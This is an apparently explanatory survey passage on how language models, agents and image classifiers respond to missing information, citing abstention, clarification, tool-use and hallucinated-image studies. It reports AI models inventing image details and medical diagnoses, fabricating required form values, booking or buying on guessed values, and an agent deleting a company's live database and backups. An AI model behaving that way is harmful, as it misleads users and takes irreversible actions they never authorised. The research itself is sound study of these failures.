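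An incomplete request has no such list. If a user asks for a dog's dose of a drug given at 5 mg per kg but leaves out the dog's weight, every possible weight gives a plausible dose. The question reads like any other dosing question, and the gap becomes apparent only when someone tries to calculate the dose and finds no weight. If the model assumes a weight, even that sign disappears. The table shows four possible responses and what happens after each if the dog weighs 4 kg and should get 20 mg.

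| Response | Example | Result for a 4 kg dog |
|---|---|---|
| Filled answer | "Give her 50 mg." | She gets two and a half times the prescribed dose |
| Answer with a stated assumption | "Assuming she weighs 10 kg, give her 50 mg." | The owner can see that the weight is wrong |
| Question | "How much does she weigh?" | The owner replies and the assistant calculates 20 mg |
| Abstention | "I can't work out the dose without her weight." | The owner learns what is missing and has to ask again |

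The other three answers tell the owner that the weight is missing, so only the one that assumes 10 kg, a learned default, counts as gap-filling. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) describes the same behaviour in school maths problems, where models assume a common number of students for a campus and calculate with it.

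### How often assistants abstain or ask

Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta provided the usual baseline in 2025 by testing 20 models on 20 datasets, with over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some questions were incomplete, while others rested on false premises, concerned recent events or had no known answer. The team made incomplete maths problems by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary ones. They also counted caveats, clarifying questions and partial answers as abstention, so the last three responses in the table would probably all qualify.

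Even so, no model did well on every set of questions. Abstention rates ranged from nearly perfect on questions widely known to have no known answer to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical cases with details removed. Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion weights differed very little in how often they abstained. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before the final answer, did worse. Two of them abstained 24% less on average than comparable models without the reasoning training. Letting them reason at greater length raised their accuracy on reasoning tasks but generally lowered abstention further.

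Newer models are much better at recognising an incomplete problem when asked to look for gaps. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, gave models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash logic problems with one to four facts missing, and asked how many more facts they needed. The models called an incomplete problem complete only 0.6% of the time. But when two facts were missing, they gave the right number less than half the time, and underestimated about four times as often as they overestimated. When they could request facts one by one in conversation, they often stopped before they had enough. A model that asks a good question may therefore still fill in other missing facts itself.

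Users don't normally ask an assistant to check their questions for missing information. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that over half of 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant lacked critical information. It also reports that models asked for that information in fewer than 11% of such cases, and that larger models were not clearly better. The paper doesn't explain how the queries were judged, so the "over half" figure is hard to assess.

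The 11% figure comes from a test using 250 complete queries that the researchers made vague on purpose. In one version they hid what the user wanted done, and in another they also removed most of the details. A request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". On the vaguest versions, GPT-5.4 asked a question 10.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6%. Four open models, with 8 billion to 120 billion weights, asked between 1.2% and 3.6% of the time. All three commercial models had successors by the time the paper appeared, so the newest assistants may ask more often.

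A response that answered and then ended with a question was scored as an answer, so the low rates of asking leave out some responses that invited a correction. The two people who checked the vague queries judged that at least 96% of the queries called for a question, but they could also see the complete versions, which made the missing information easy to notice.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the low rates to post-training on single exchanges, with rewards for direct answers. This resembles the scoring that rewards guessing at birthdays. They tried two remedies on the open model Qwen3.5-27B. The first was a prompt telling the model it could ask a question when necessary. The second was further training in which the model compared possible questions and received more reward for those that recovered more of the missing information. The table shows how often each version asked.

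| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Aim hidden | Aim and most details hidden | Complete query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| With the prompt | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| With the further training | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

Prompting made the model ask more questions, but it asked about as often when nothing was missing as when something was. The trained model learned to tell these cases apart, though its training used a simulated user who always answered relevant questions cooperatively.

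### What the missing information costs

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to name the likely conditions and decide what care to seek. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they liked, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. When the models received the whole scenario themselves, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. Zhang and colleagues also cite this study as evidence that diagnostic accuracy falls from 94.9% to 34.5% when users leave out symptoms, but the lower figure measures the participants' answers, not the models'.

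Incomplete questions explain only part of this drop. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases. The rate of naming a relevant condition therefore fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the person's final answer. The second fall occurred after the model had named a relevant condition. The first has several causes. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only partial information, although in 7 of those the user added symptoms later. They also found that models sometimes misunderstood what users had written.

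*What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) directly compares incomplete questions with complete ones. Choi, Son and colleagues collected 653 questions that people had posted with pictures in Korean online communities, and wrote a second version of each that spelled out what the user had left unsaid. For example, "How do I remove this?" became a question about the metal fitting left in a ceiling after the owner took down a white hook. GPT-5 scored 48.0% on the original questions and 57.6% on the rewritten ones. The much smaller GPT-5 Nano improved more, from 21.2% to 43.0%.

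Those gains probably overstate how much the omissions lowered scores. The rewritten questions also described the picture and sometimes named things the user had not, such as the video game in a screenshot, so the model no longer had to recognise the game itself. Still, GPT-5 gained more from the rewritten questions (9.6 points) than from searching the web with the original ones (7.6 points), since a search helps little until the model has worked out what the user wants.

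### Partly covered reference material

Companies often give an assistant reference documents and expect it to answer from them, but the documents may cover only part of a customer's question. Most tests give the whole response a single score. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) instead scored each part separately.

He wrote five questions of three parts each, on subjects such as UK immigration and university admissions, and paired each with six sets of reference notes that covered different parts. One user asks whether they must pay the health surcharge for immigrants, whether healthcare is then free, and whether it covers their family. One set of notes covers the first and third parts but omits what the payment buys. A reader could easily draw the unsupported conclusion that care is free for the whole family.

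Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts that the notes didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. When Mohammadi added a short instruction to answer only from the notes and to say when they didn't cover something, the rates fell to 0% and 6%. However, Llama also began to withhold answers on 7% of the parts that the notes did cover.

The original prompt described the assistant only as an adviser and the notes as its reference material. It did not specify whether the assistant could also use its own knowledge, so the developer's instructions had a gap too. Both models behaved as if this was allowed. True claims still counted as unsupported if they were not backed by the notes, so the 71% and 90% measure how often the models went beyond the notes, and the share of false claims is unknown.

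With the instruction in place, most of the remaining errors were small exaggerations. One model's answer gave 6.5 as the required score in an English test, but in the notes this was the requirement for most programmes, not all. A note that many job sites prohibit bots became a plain "No". These errors are harder for a user to catch than an invented fee, because the source contains something very similar.

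They are also hard to count. Mohammadi used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge the responses, then scored them again with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| Model and prompt | Unsupported claims on uncovered parts, Haiku and Sonnet as judge | Unsupported additions on covered parts, Haiku and Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, original prompt | 71%, 85% | 25%, 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original prompt | 90%, 93% | 26%, 41% |
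| Claude Haiku 4.5, with the instruction | 0%, 2% | 2%, 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with the instruction | 6%, 9% | 8%, 19% |

The instruction had an effect under both judges' scoring, but the comparison of the two models depended on the judge. With the original prompt, Haiku handled more parts correctly than Llama by the first judge's scores, while the second judge's scores showed no clear difference. The study is a small pilot with 30 cases and two models, and one person wrote the questions, the notes and the scoring rules. RAGAS, a standard automatic check, did no better as a detector. It measures the share of statements that the source supports, so statements acknowledging missing information lowered a response's score.

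### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

A reasoning model sometimes writes in its intermediate text that a quantity is missing, then gives a number as its final answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reported that such models' internal states distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but that the models fail to say when a problem can't be solved. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a second model to check separately whether the reasoning showed any recognition that information was missing and whether the final answer was an abstention.

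DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B identified the gap in 45.3% of incomplete questions and abstained on 18.6%. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking identified it in 52.9% and abstained on 21.1%. Out of 100 incomplete questions, the DeepSeek model missed the gap in about 55, identified it but answered anyway in about 27, and abstained on about 19. If it had abstained whenever it identified a gap, it would still have filled the gap in more than half of the questions.

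Gu and colleagues tried to fix both steps by training the models to judge first and solve second. The model has to begin by listing what the question provides and deciding whether that is enough. If it decides that the question is unanswerable, it must stop and say so. The main part of the reward during reinforcement learning was:

- 1 point for abstaining on an incomplete question or correctly answering a complete one;
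- 0 points for answering an incomplete question or getting a complete one wrong;
- −1 point for abstaining on a complete question.

Further terms rewarded the model for acting on its own verdict and for keeping failed attempts at incomplete questions short. The researchers also tried simply telling the model to check for missing information before answering.

| Model | Version | Gap recognised | Abstained | Complete questions answered correctly |
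|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Unchanged | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek | Instruction | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek | Judge first | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen | Unchanged | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Qwen | Instruction | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen | Judge first | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

After the training, both models abstained almost every time they detected a gap. But Qwen detected hardly any more gaps than it had with the instruction, and still missed about 27 in 100. Both models also scored four or five percentage points lower on complete questions. That drop may be acceptable in a medical service but annoying in a homework helper.

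Tsvilodub and colleagues studied what models do after noticing that a question is missing information. The models they tested first mentioned this within about the first quarter of their reasoning, then continued reasoning. For comparison, the researchers gave similar questions to people and analysed the responses of 83. People recognised incomplete questions well above chance and spent about as long on them as on complete ones.

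The researchers then fine-tuned four small models, with 4 to 8 billion weights, using a reward that penalises continued reasoning:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is right, 0 if not) − 0.5 × (share of the reasoning after the first mention of missing information)

Suppose a model mentions the gap in sentence 10, writes 30 more sentences and then abstains. Three quarters of its reasoning comes after the mention, so the reward is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.625. If it stops after sentence 12 and abstains, the reward is about 0.92. If it writes all 40 sentences and guesses, the reward is 0.125. A model could also raise its reward by delaying the first mention, but the researchers found that the mention stayed in roughly the same place or came earlier.

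Abstention on questions that called for it rose by 17.5 percentage points on average (the paper's abstract gives 14.7%), and the reasoning became 44% shorter. Accuracy on complete questions fell by 3 points. However, a reward for correct responses alone also improved abstention, as did one with a plain length penalty, so the experiment does not show that efficiency makes a model abstain. The new reward's advantage was its balance between shorter reasoning and accuracy. The plain length penalty shortened the reasoning much more but lowered accuracy on complete questions by 9 points, while the reward for correctness alone lowered it by 2 points and left the reasoning nearly as long as before.

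The gap between detecting a flaw in a question and acting on it also appears outside maths. Tang and colleagues cite work by Su and Cardie in which models often identified a question as ambiguous when asked directly, but answered it anyway in ordinary use.

### Pictures that nobody attached

A missing attachment should be the easiest gap to notice, because the question mentions a picture that isn't in the input. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested this by sending models questions about images in 20 categories, from medicine to everyday scenes, without the images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind researchers commonly use in such tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

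The invented details included number plates and expiry dates. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. It sometimes reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, but overall it more often reported diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma. A user whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could therefore receive a cancer diagnosis.

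*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the model treats a missing image like the lender's empty employment box, and averages its answer over the images that the training data makes likely for that question. If one kind of image dominates, the model answers roughly as if it had received an image of that kind. People tend to take and share medical images because something is wrong, so the most likely image shows a disease. The averaging is a hypothesis, but it fits the excess of diseases that Asadi and colleagues found.

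Training does little to prevent this. The training data normally contains no questions with missing or mismatched images, so the loss never penalises a model for answering one. A model can also score well while ignoring the images if the wording of the questions gives away the answers. Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six image benchmarks when they received no images. The team also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. Without any X-rays, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on a held-out test. A developer who checks only accuracy could miss the problem.

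Giving models an explicit "unknown" option does not help much either. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) tested this on seven open models. With no image, six never chose "unknown" and the seventh chose it 11% of the time. When given an image covered in heavy noise instead, two of those six chose it about 80% of the time. Those two could evidently use the option, but a missing image did not prompt them to.

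Ahmed and colleagues paired each of 3,000 training questions with its proper image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image, and trained models to decline in the last three cases. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the share of invalid images that still got a confident answer fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Blank images stopped causing the error. Most of the remaining errors came from wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray, which a hospital would find hardest to spot. The trained models also declined some valid images. In four runs of one model that differed only in random seed, the share of valid images declined ranged from 3.5% to 25%.

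### When to answer under a stated assumption

An assistant that queried every missing detail would be tiresome. Many gaps have an obvious filling, and many wrong guesses are cheap to correct. A rough rule compares the cost of asking with the expected cost of an assumption that is wrong and goes unnoticed:

ask if c < (1 − p) × (1 − q) × L

Here c is the burden of a question on the user, p is the probability that the assumption is right, q is the probability that the user catches a wrong one, and L is the harm from acting on a wrong one, with c and L both measured in minutes. Suppose a question takes half a minute, assumptions are right 80% of the time, and users catch 90% of the wrong ones. If an uncaught error wastes one minute, as American spelling in a British letter might, the right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.02 minutes, so the assistant should answer and state the assumption. If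 the harm is as bad as losing 100 minutes, the right-hand side is 2 minutes and the assistant should ask.

Stating the assumption matters because it raises q. If the assistant says only "50 mg", the owner has little chance of catching the error. If it adds "assuming she weighs 10 kg", nearly every owner will catch it, because they know roughly how big their dog is. Stating the assumption helps much less when the user cannot judge whether it is right. In Bean and colleagues' study, 34.0% of the conditions that the models suggested were correct, compared with 38.7% of those that users put in their final answers, so users barely separated the good suggestions from the bad.

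p also varies by subject. Huang and colleagues report that a model with 30 billion weights chose the correct answer in 60% to 70% of MediQ's medical cases from the incomplete opening information alone, so refusing to answer would often have withheld a correct answer. But a patient would not want a diagnosis that is wrong about a third of the time when a few questions could improve it.

Sometimes the assistant can avoid the choice by giving the rule. It can tell the owner that the dose is 5 mg per kilogram, so a 4 kg dog gets 20 mg and a 30 kg dog gets 150 mg. The owner gets a usable answer immediately, and the assistant doesn't have to assume the dog's weight. This is practical when one number is missing, but the complete queries that Zhang and colleagues collected contained between four and five details on average, and an answer that covered every combination would be unreadable.

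Benchmarks differ in whether they treat a stated assumption as good behaviour. Kirichenko and colleagues count a caveat as abstention, while Zhang and colleagues count the same response as a failure to ask. Under Mohammadi's rules, a hedge does not excuse an unsupported claim. Developers will therefore get a different assistant depending on which score they train against.

A model can also state an assumption only if it has detected that it is making one. For about half of Gu and colleagues' incomplete questions, the unmodified models' reasoning did not mention a gap. A stated assumption protects users only if they read it before anyone acts on it, which is usual in a chat but not when a software agent acts on its assumptions immediately.

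## Software agents that act on incomplete instructions

Unlike a chat assistant, a software agent may act on an assumption before the user has read it. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web search, a file editor or a booking service. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent works. The model proposes a command, a program called a harness runs it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to propose the next command, until the work ends. Depending on the settings, a person approves every command, only the risky ones, or none.

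### How a missing detail becomes a booking

Suppose a user writes, "Book me a hotel in York for the conference on Friday." The conference continues on Saturday, so the user needs two nights but doesn't mention it. The booking tool accepts a call only if it includes a city, an arrival date, a number of nights and a number of guests. Developers call these values parameters. The agent then proceeds as follows:

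1. The model searches for a room in York on Friday, for one night and one guest. The city and date come from the user, and the other two values are learned defaults.
2. The tool returns a list of rooms that are free on Friday night. The cheapest is not available on Saturday.
3. The model books the cheapest room at a non-refundable rate.
4. The hotel's confirmation gives Saturday as the departure date, so the model buys a train ticket home for Saturday morning.
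5. The model tells the user that the hotel and train are booked.

The assumption enters in step 1, when the model has to write a number of nights. The record of the task now contains "nights: 1" in the same format as "city: York", and nothing marks it as a guess. The model chooses each later step according to

P(next action | request, earlier calls, results so far),

so it treats both values as facts. By step 4 the guess even looks better supported, because the hotel's confirmation repeats it. The user can spot the error in the final message, but by then has paid for a room and a train that don't fit the trip.

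### Function calls with a value missing

*Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) measures how often models act despite such gaps. It uses 223 pairs of requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use. Each pair consists of a complete request for a change, such as placing an order or moving a file, and the same request with a value or a necessary tool missing. A model should make the change when the request is complete and hold back when it isn't. Looking something up counts as holding back. A model that always acts, or never does, scores 50%.

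GPT-5.4 scored highest of seven models, with 80.7%. It acted on 83.4% of the complete requests and held back on 78.0% of the incomplete ones, compared with 52.0% to 66.8% for the other models. Qwen3.8-Max usually looked for the missing information before it stopped. When a user asked to buy shares but didn't name the company, it checked the account balance and the watchlist, then wrote that it should not guess the symbol for an irreversible trade.

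The leaderboard's official score doesn't reward models for holding back when information is missing. The scoring program skips the turn with the missing information, and the simulated user follows a fixed script, so it can't answer questions. When Liu and Han added an instruction to act without asking, GPT-5.4 attempted a change on 22.8% of the turns with a missing value, up from 11.4%. Its official score in the missing-information category rose from 31.5% to 45.0%, although it had become no better at telling complete requests from incomplete ones.

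Most of the gain came from other turns, where the model had previously stopped too early, so the leaderboard doesn't reward guessing directly. But a developer who chose the higher-scoring prompt would still get a model that guesses more. Kalai and colleagues found a similar problem in tests of factual knowledge, which give no credit for "I don't know".

### Required fields

The lender could make the employment box compulsory, because applicants know whether they have a job. But when a model fills in the form, a compulsory box can lead it to invent an answer. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed 13 models a social-media post with its like and reply counts, but not the text of the replies, and asked how people had reacted. The table shows how often the models invented a reaction in each answer format.

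| Model | Prose | Form with an "insufficient evidence" option | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

Haiku and Opus scored low in the last column mainly because they refused to fill in the form and explained why in prose. These responses were honest, but they would break a program that expects a completed form.

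Usman also tested support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 chose a mood for the customer, such as "frustrated", in all 20 cases. It never invented a customer quotation, and wrote "no quote available" instead. A model can write that in a text field, but it can only give a similar answer from a fixed list of moods if the developer adds an option for it. Adding one is easy, but the results for Sonnet and the open models show that some models will rarely use it.

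Instructions helped less than the format did. Telling models not to infer a reaction reduced inventions in prose from 39% to 4%, but GPT-5.5 still filled the required fields in every trial. Instructions worked better for Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) in *PEN-STACK*. They asked three models for 240 quantities needed to design changes to a genome, which the models could not calculate without special software. The models invented at least 97.1% of them. When told not to, two invented none and the third invented five. These models could leave a quantity unknown, which Usman's required fields did not allow.

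Ali and colleagues then gave the models tools that return an explicit "unknown" when they have no valid result. This stopped all three models from inventing anything, but the smallest obtained only 27% of the quantities, too few to make it much use as an assistant. The other two obtained 81% and 84%.

### Acting without a usable task

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 400 moments from the middle of recorded tasks in three simulated environments and replaced the entire task description with "xxxx". Five models each responded ten times to every case. They were still given the earlier actions, the current situation and the available actions, and the prompt allowed them to ask the user a question.

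| Environment | GPT-5.6 Sol acted | GPT-5.6 Sol asked about the task | Range of acting, all five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 81.3% | 18.7% | 73–99% |
| ScienceWorld (school science experiments) | 36.7% | 63.3% | 37–92% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 94.6% | 5.4% | 92–99% |

The models acted mostly when the next step was obvious. For example, an agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe can open the safe. In household cases like this, GPT-5.6 Sol acted 99.7% of the time, compared with 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination.

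Some models wrote that the task was missing and continued anyway. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash mentioned the missing task in 920 of its 960 shopping actions. Qwen3.5-Plus was on a page selling curtains, where the previous action had selected grey. It wrote that the user's goal was not stated, inferred that grey must have been a requirement because it had clicked on it, and bought the curtains. As with "nights: 1" in the York booking, the model treated an earlier action as evidence of what the user wanted.

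A model that doesn't know the task can sometimes reasonably continue it, because the earlier steps came from an agent that did. If that agent carried a phone to a safe, the task was probably to put the phone inside. The earlier steps are much weaker evidence when the task is a purchase, because the product may meet only some of the user's requirements. The models could also have asked what the task was.

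Liu and colleagues suggest that training encourages this behaviour. When developers fine-tune a model on recorded tasks, it can reduce its prediction error either by checking the task description or by continuing a familiar sequence of actions. The researchers fine-tuned seven models and found that attention to the task description (the weight the network gives those words) generally fell during training, while attention to the current situation rose.

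Attention is only an indirect measure of what a model relies on, so the researchers also replaced the original task with one for which the recorded next action was wrong. In most settings, models with more training took that action more often. The researchers then added a penalty to the loss for responses that had become less dependent on the task description. For Qwen3-8B, this raised average success on unfamiliar kinds of task from 42.5% to 47.6%.

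### Coding agents with incomplete reports

Programmers often give coding agents a bug report and ask them to fix the bug. *Ambig-SWE*, by Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), tested what happens when the report is incomplete. The team used a language model to shorten 500 real reports, then gave the agents either the full report, the short one, or the short one plus a simulated user who could answer questions.

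Agents that asked questions solved up to 74% more problems than they did with the short report alone. By asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it had with the full report. However, the researchers had required the agents to ask, and the agents almost never asked unless prompted. Real reports have similar gaps. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined 112 reports that human reviewers had rated as seriously incomplete, and 65% lacked information about the error itself.

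In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 computer tasks. They removed different kinds of information and checked whether the agent finished the work and whether it kept to the intended rules.

| Missing from the instructions | Finished the work | Kept the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
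| Context, such as which data source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules, such as which data is off limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents that stopped to ask received no reply, which explains some of the unfinished work. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that asked had received the complete instructions, the success rate would have risen by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when the rules were missing.

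The last row shows that some gaps give an agent little reason to ask. It doesn't show carelessness, because an agent can't follow a rule it hasn't been given. An agent may be unable to continue without a goal, but it can finish the job without detecting that a rule is missing.

An unclear target is easier to notice but still dangerous. Ji and colleagues gave agents 69 maintenance tasks for code and servers, with the instructions worded in 32 ways. When an instruction named the exact object to change, agents that acted made only the requested change 67.9% of the time. This fell to 8.6% with the vaguest wording, which used phrases such as "the old one" that fitted several objects. The agents usually picked a plausible object they found and changed it. They did ask more often as the target became less clear, perhaps because they could see the candidates and ask which one the user meant.

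### Research agents

Research agents search for documents and write long reports with citations. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, an October 2026 study, began with questions that three junior researchers had rewritten after an unsatisfactory answer. The first versions most often lacked a limit on the subject, such as a period or population (45%), or a precise technical term (37%). The team removed similar details from benchmark questions and sorted the agents' responses into three groups:

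- unaware, if the agent answered without mentioning a gap;
- assume, if it stated an assumption and answered;
- ask, if it asked the user for clarification.

The table gives results for the vaguest questions in one of the three benchmarks. Scores are out of 1 and measure how well each answer covers what the complete question required.

| Agent | Unaware | Assume | Ask | Score, complete and vague question |
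|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 87.2% | 12.6% | 0.2% | 0.79, 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 74.3% | 7.6% | 18.1% | 0.61, 0.22 |
| Tongyi-DR | 92.8% | 6.0% | 1.2% | 0.84, 0.33 |

Some of this drop was unavoidable, because no agent could know which details the researchers had removed. But the agents' reports gave readers little warning. One question was about using tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after tonsil surgery. After the researchers removed the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about people coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. For the two agents that cite sources, the citations supported the text about as well as before, so checking them would not have revealed the problem.

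In three of the four kinds of incomplete question, answers lost more quality when the agent stated an assumption than when it didn't notice anything missing. Stating the assumption may not have caused the loss, because agents may have noticed mainly the larger gaps, which would have lowered the score anyway. Readers can at least see what to correct when the assumption is stated, though the agent may then have to repeat the whole search.

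### When a question is worth its cost

As with chat assistants, whether to ask depends on the cost of a question, c, and the harm from acting on a wrong assumption, L. An agent may act before the user can catch a mistake, in which case it should ask if

chance of error > c / L.

If a question takes the user 1 minute to answer and a wrong assumption wastes 60, asking saves time on average when the chance that the assumption is wrong exceeds 1 in 60, or about 1.7%. Suppose one in five people who send a request like the York one need more than one night. Assuming one night then wastes an average of 12 minutes per request, compared with the 1 minute it takes to answer a question.

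Small risks also add up. If an agent fills in ten details, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, none of them justifies a separate question. But the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If any error wastes 60 minutes, the expected loss is 5.7 minutes, so it is worth showing the user all ten in one message that takes a minute to check.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned this reasoning into a procedure for choosing questions. The model imagines the possible answers to a question and estimates how good its best action would be after each:

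net value of a question = Σ P(answer) × (value of the best action after that answer) − (value of the best action now) − c

The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive net value. In tests that included medical diagnosis, flight choices and shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Its weakness is that it relies on the model's own probability estimates. With a threshold of 1 in 60, the model would have to distinguish a 1% chance of error from a 3% chance, and if it is overconfident, it will not ask.

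Waiting for a reply adds to the time a question takes. If the user replies after half an hour and the agent does nothing meanwhile, the question takes 31 minutes and the threshold rises to 52%. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) analyses this problem for one person who oversees several agents. An agent can reduce the delay by asking early and doing work that doesn't depend on the answer while it waits.

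An agent can also search existing records, but each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and a search finds it half the time when it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10% chance. Searching before asking the person can still be worthwhile because it saves their attention for questions that only they can answer.

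### Over-asking and reversible steps

A threshold as low as 1 in 60 seems to favor asking, but Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that encouraging coding agents to ask questions didn't reliably make them ask about the right reports. Llama 3.1 70B, when encouraged, asked about over 90% of the reports that were already complete. Claude Sonnet 4, with the strongest encouragement, asked about only 3% of complete reports but still missed 18% of the incomplete ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the prompt. When the researchers made questions compulsory, the Claude Sonnet models needed fewer than Qwen because they read the code first and asked only for what they couldn't find there.

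Frequent requests for approval can also become a weak safeguard. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those actions may well be harmless, but someone who approves them out of habit is unlikely to catch a harmful one.

Developers can reduce the need for questions by making mistakes easier to undo. If the York room has free cancellation and correcting the booking takes 2 minutes, the threshold for asking rises from 1 in 60 to 1 in 2. The agent can then reasonably book one night and tell the user what it assumed.

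Agents don't yet make this distinction reliably. In Ji and colleagues' tests, they acted in 65.5% of runs when the possible damage was contained and in 64.0% when it could spread and nobody could undo it. The researchers cite a 2026 incident in which an agent, reportedly working on a test system, deleted the live database and backups of a company called PocketOS. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission for steps nobody had authorised.

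The harness can enforce a check that the model might skip, such as requiring confirmation before a payment or deletion. It can also make the model more likely to ask questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs with OpenAI's own harness and 10.5% with OpenCode, another harness. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's harness gives the model a dedicated tool for asking. For the York booking, a single confirmation before payment could show "one night, one guest, leaving Saturday", and the user could then correct the number of nights.

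## Image classifiers shown increasingly unfamiliar inputs

The agent that booked one night in York lacked a detail that its user could have supplied. When a classifier of cats and dogs receives a sharp photograph of a fox, the gap is in its training data instead. Such a classifier computes a score for each class it knows, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%:

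P(class k) = e^(score k) / [ e^(score 1) + e^(score 2) + … ]

A classifier whose only classes are cat and dog has to divide its probability between them, even when a picture shows neither. An even split would at least be a warning that the prediction is unreliable. If classifiers reliably move towards an even split as pictures become stranger, developers can predict this behaviour and watch for it, but they can do neither if the classifiers behave erratically.

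### Confident labels for meaningless images

For years most researchers thought that classifiers behaved erratically on unfamiliar inputs, partly because of the images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). An evolutionary algorithm produced these images by making random changes and keeping, for each class, the image that a classifier had so far labelled with the highest confidence. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 rounds, even though the images looked nothing like digits.

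A classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool. After 20,000 rounds, its median confidence in images resembling television static was only 21.59%, although its confidence reached 99% for 45 of the classes. A version of the program that produced regular patterns fooled it more effectively, with a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds.

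Many of the patterned images contained some feature of the object the classifier saw in them. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. A classifier can tell baseballs from the other 999 classes by the stitching alone, so training does little to teach it that a baseball is round. Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the digit classifier with an extra class for fooling images, but even after many rounds of retraining, the program found new images that fooled it.

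These images show that a classifier can confidently label meaningless pictures. Because they came from a deliberate search, they don't show that a classifier will often be given such pictures in ordinary use.

### Why confidence can grow with distance

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) contains a proof that suggests the problem is more general. The proof covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input.

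Take any image x and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number α. Because the regions are finite in number and have no dents, the scaled image eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on each score changes at a constant rate:

score of class k = α × sₖ + aₖ

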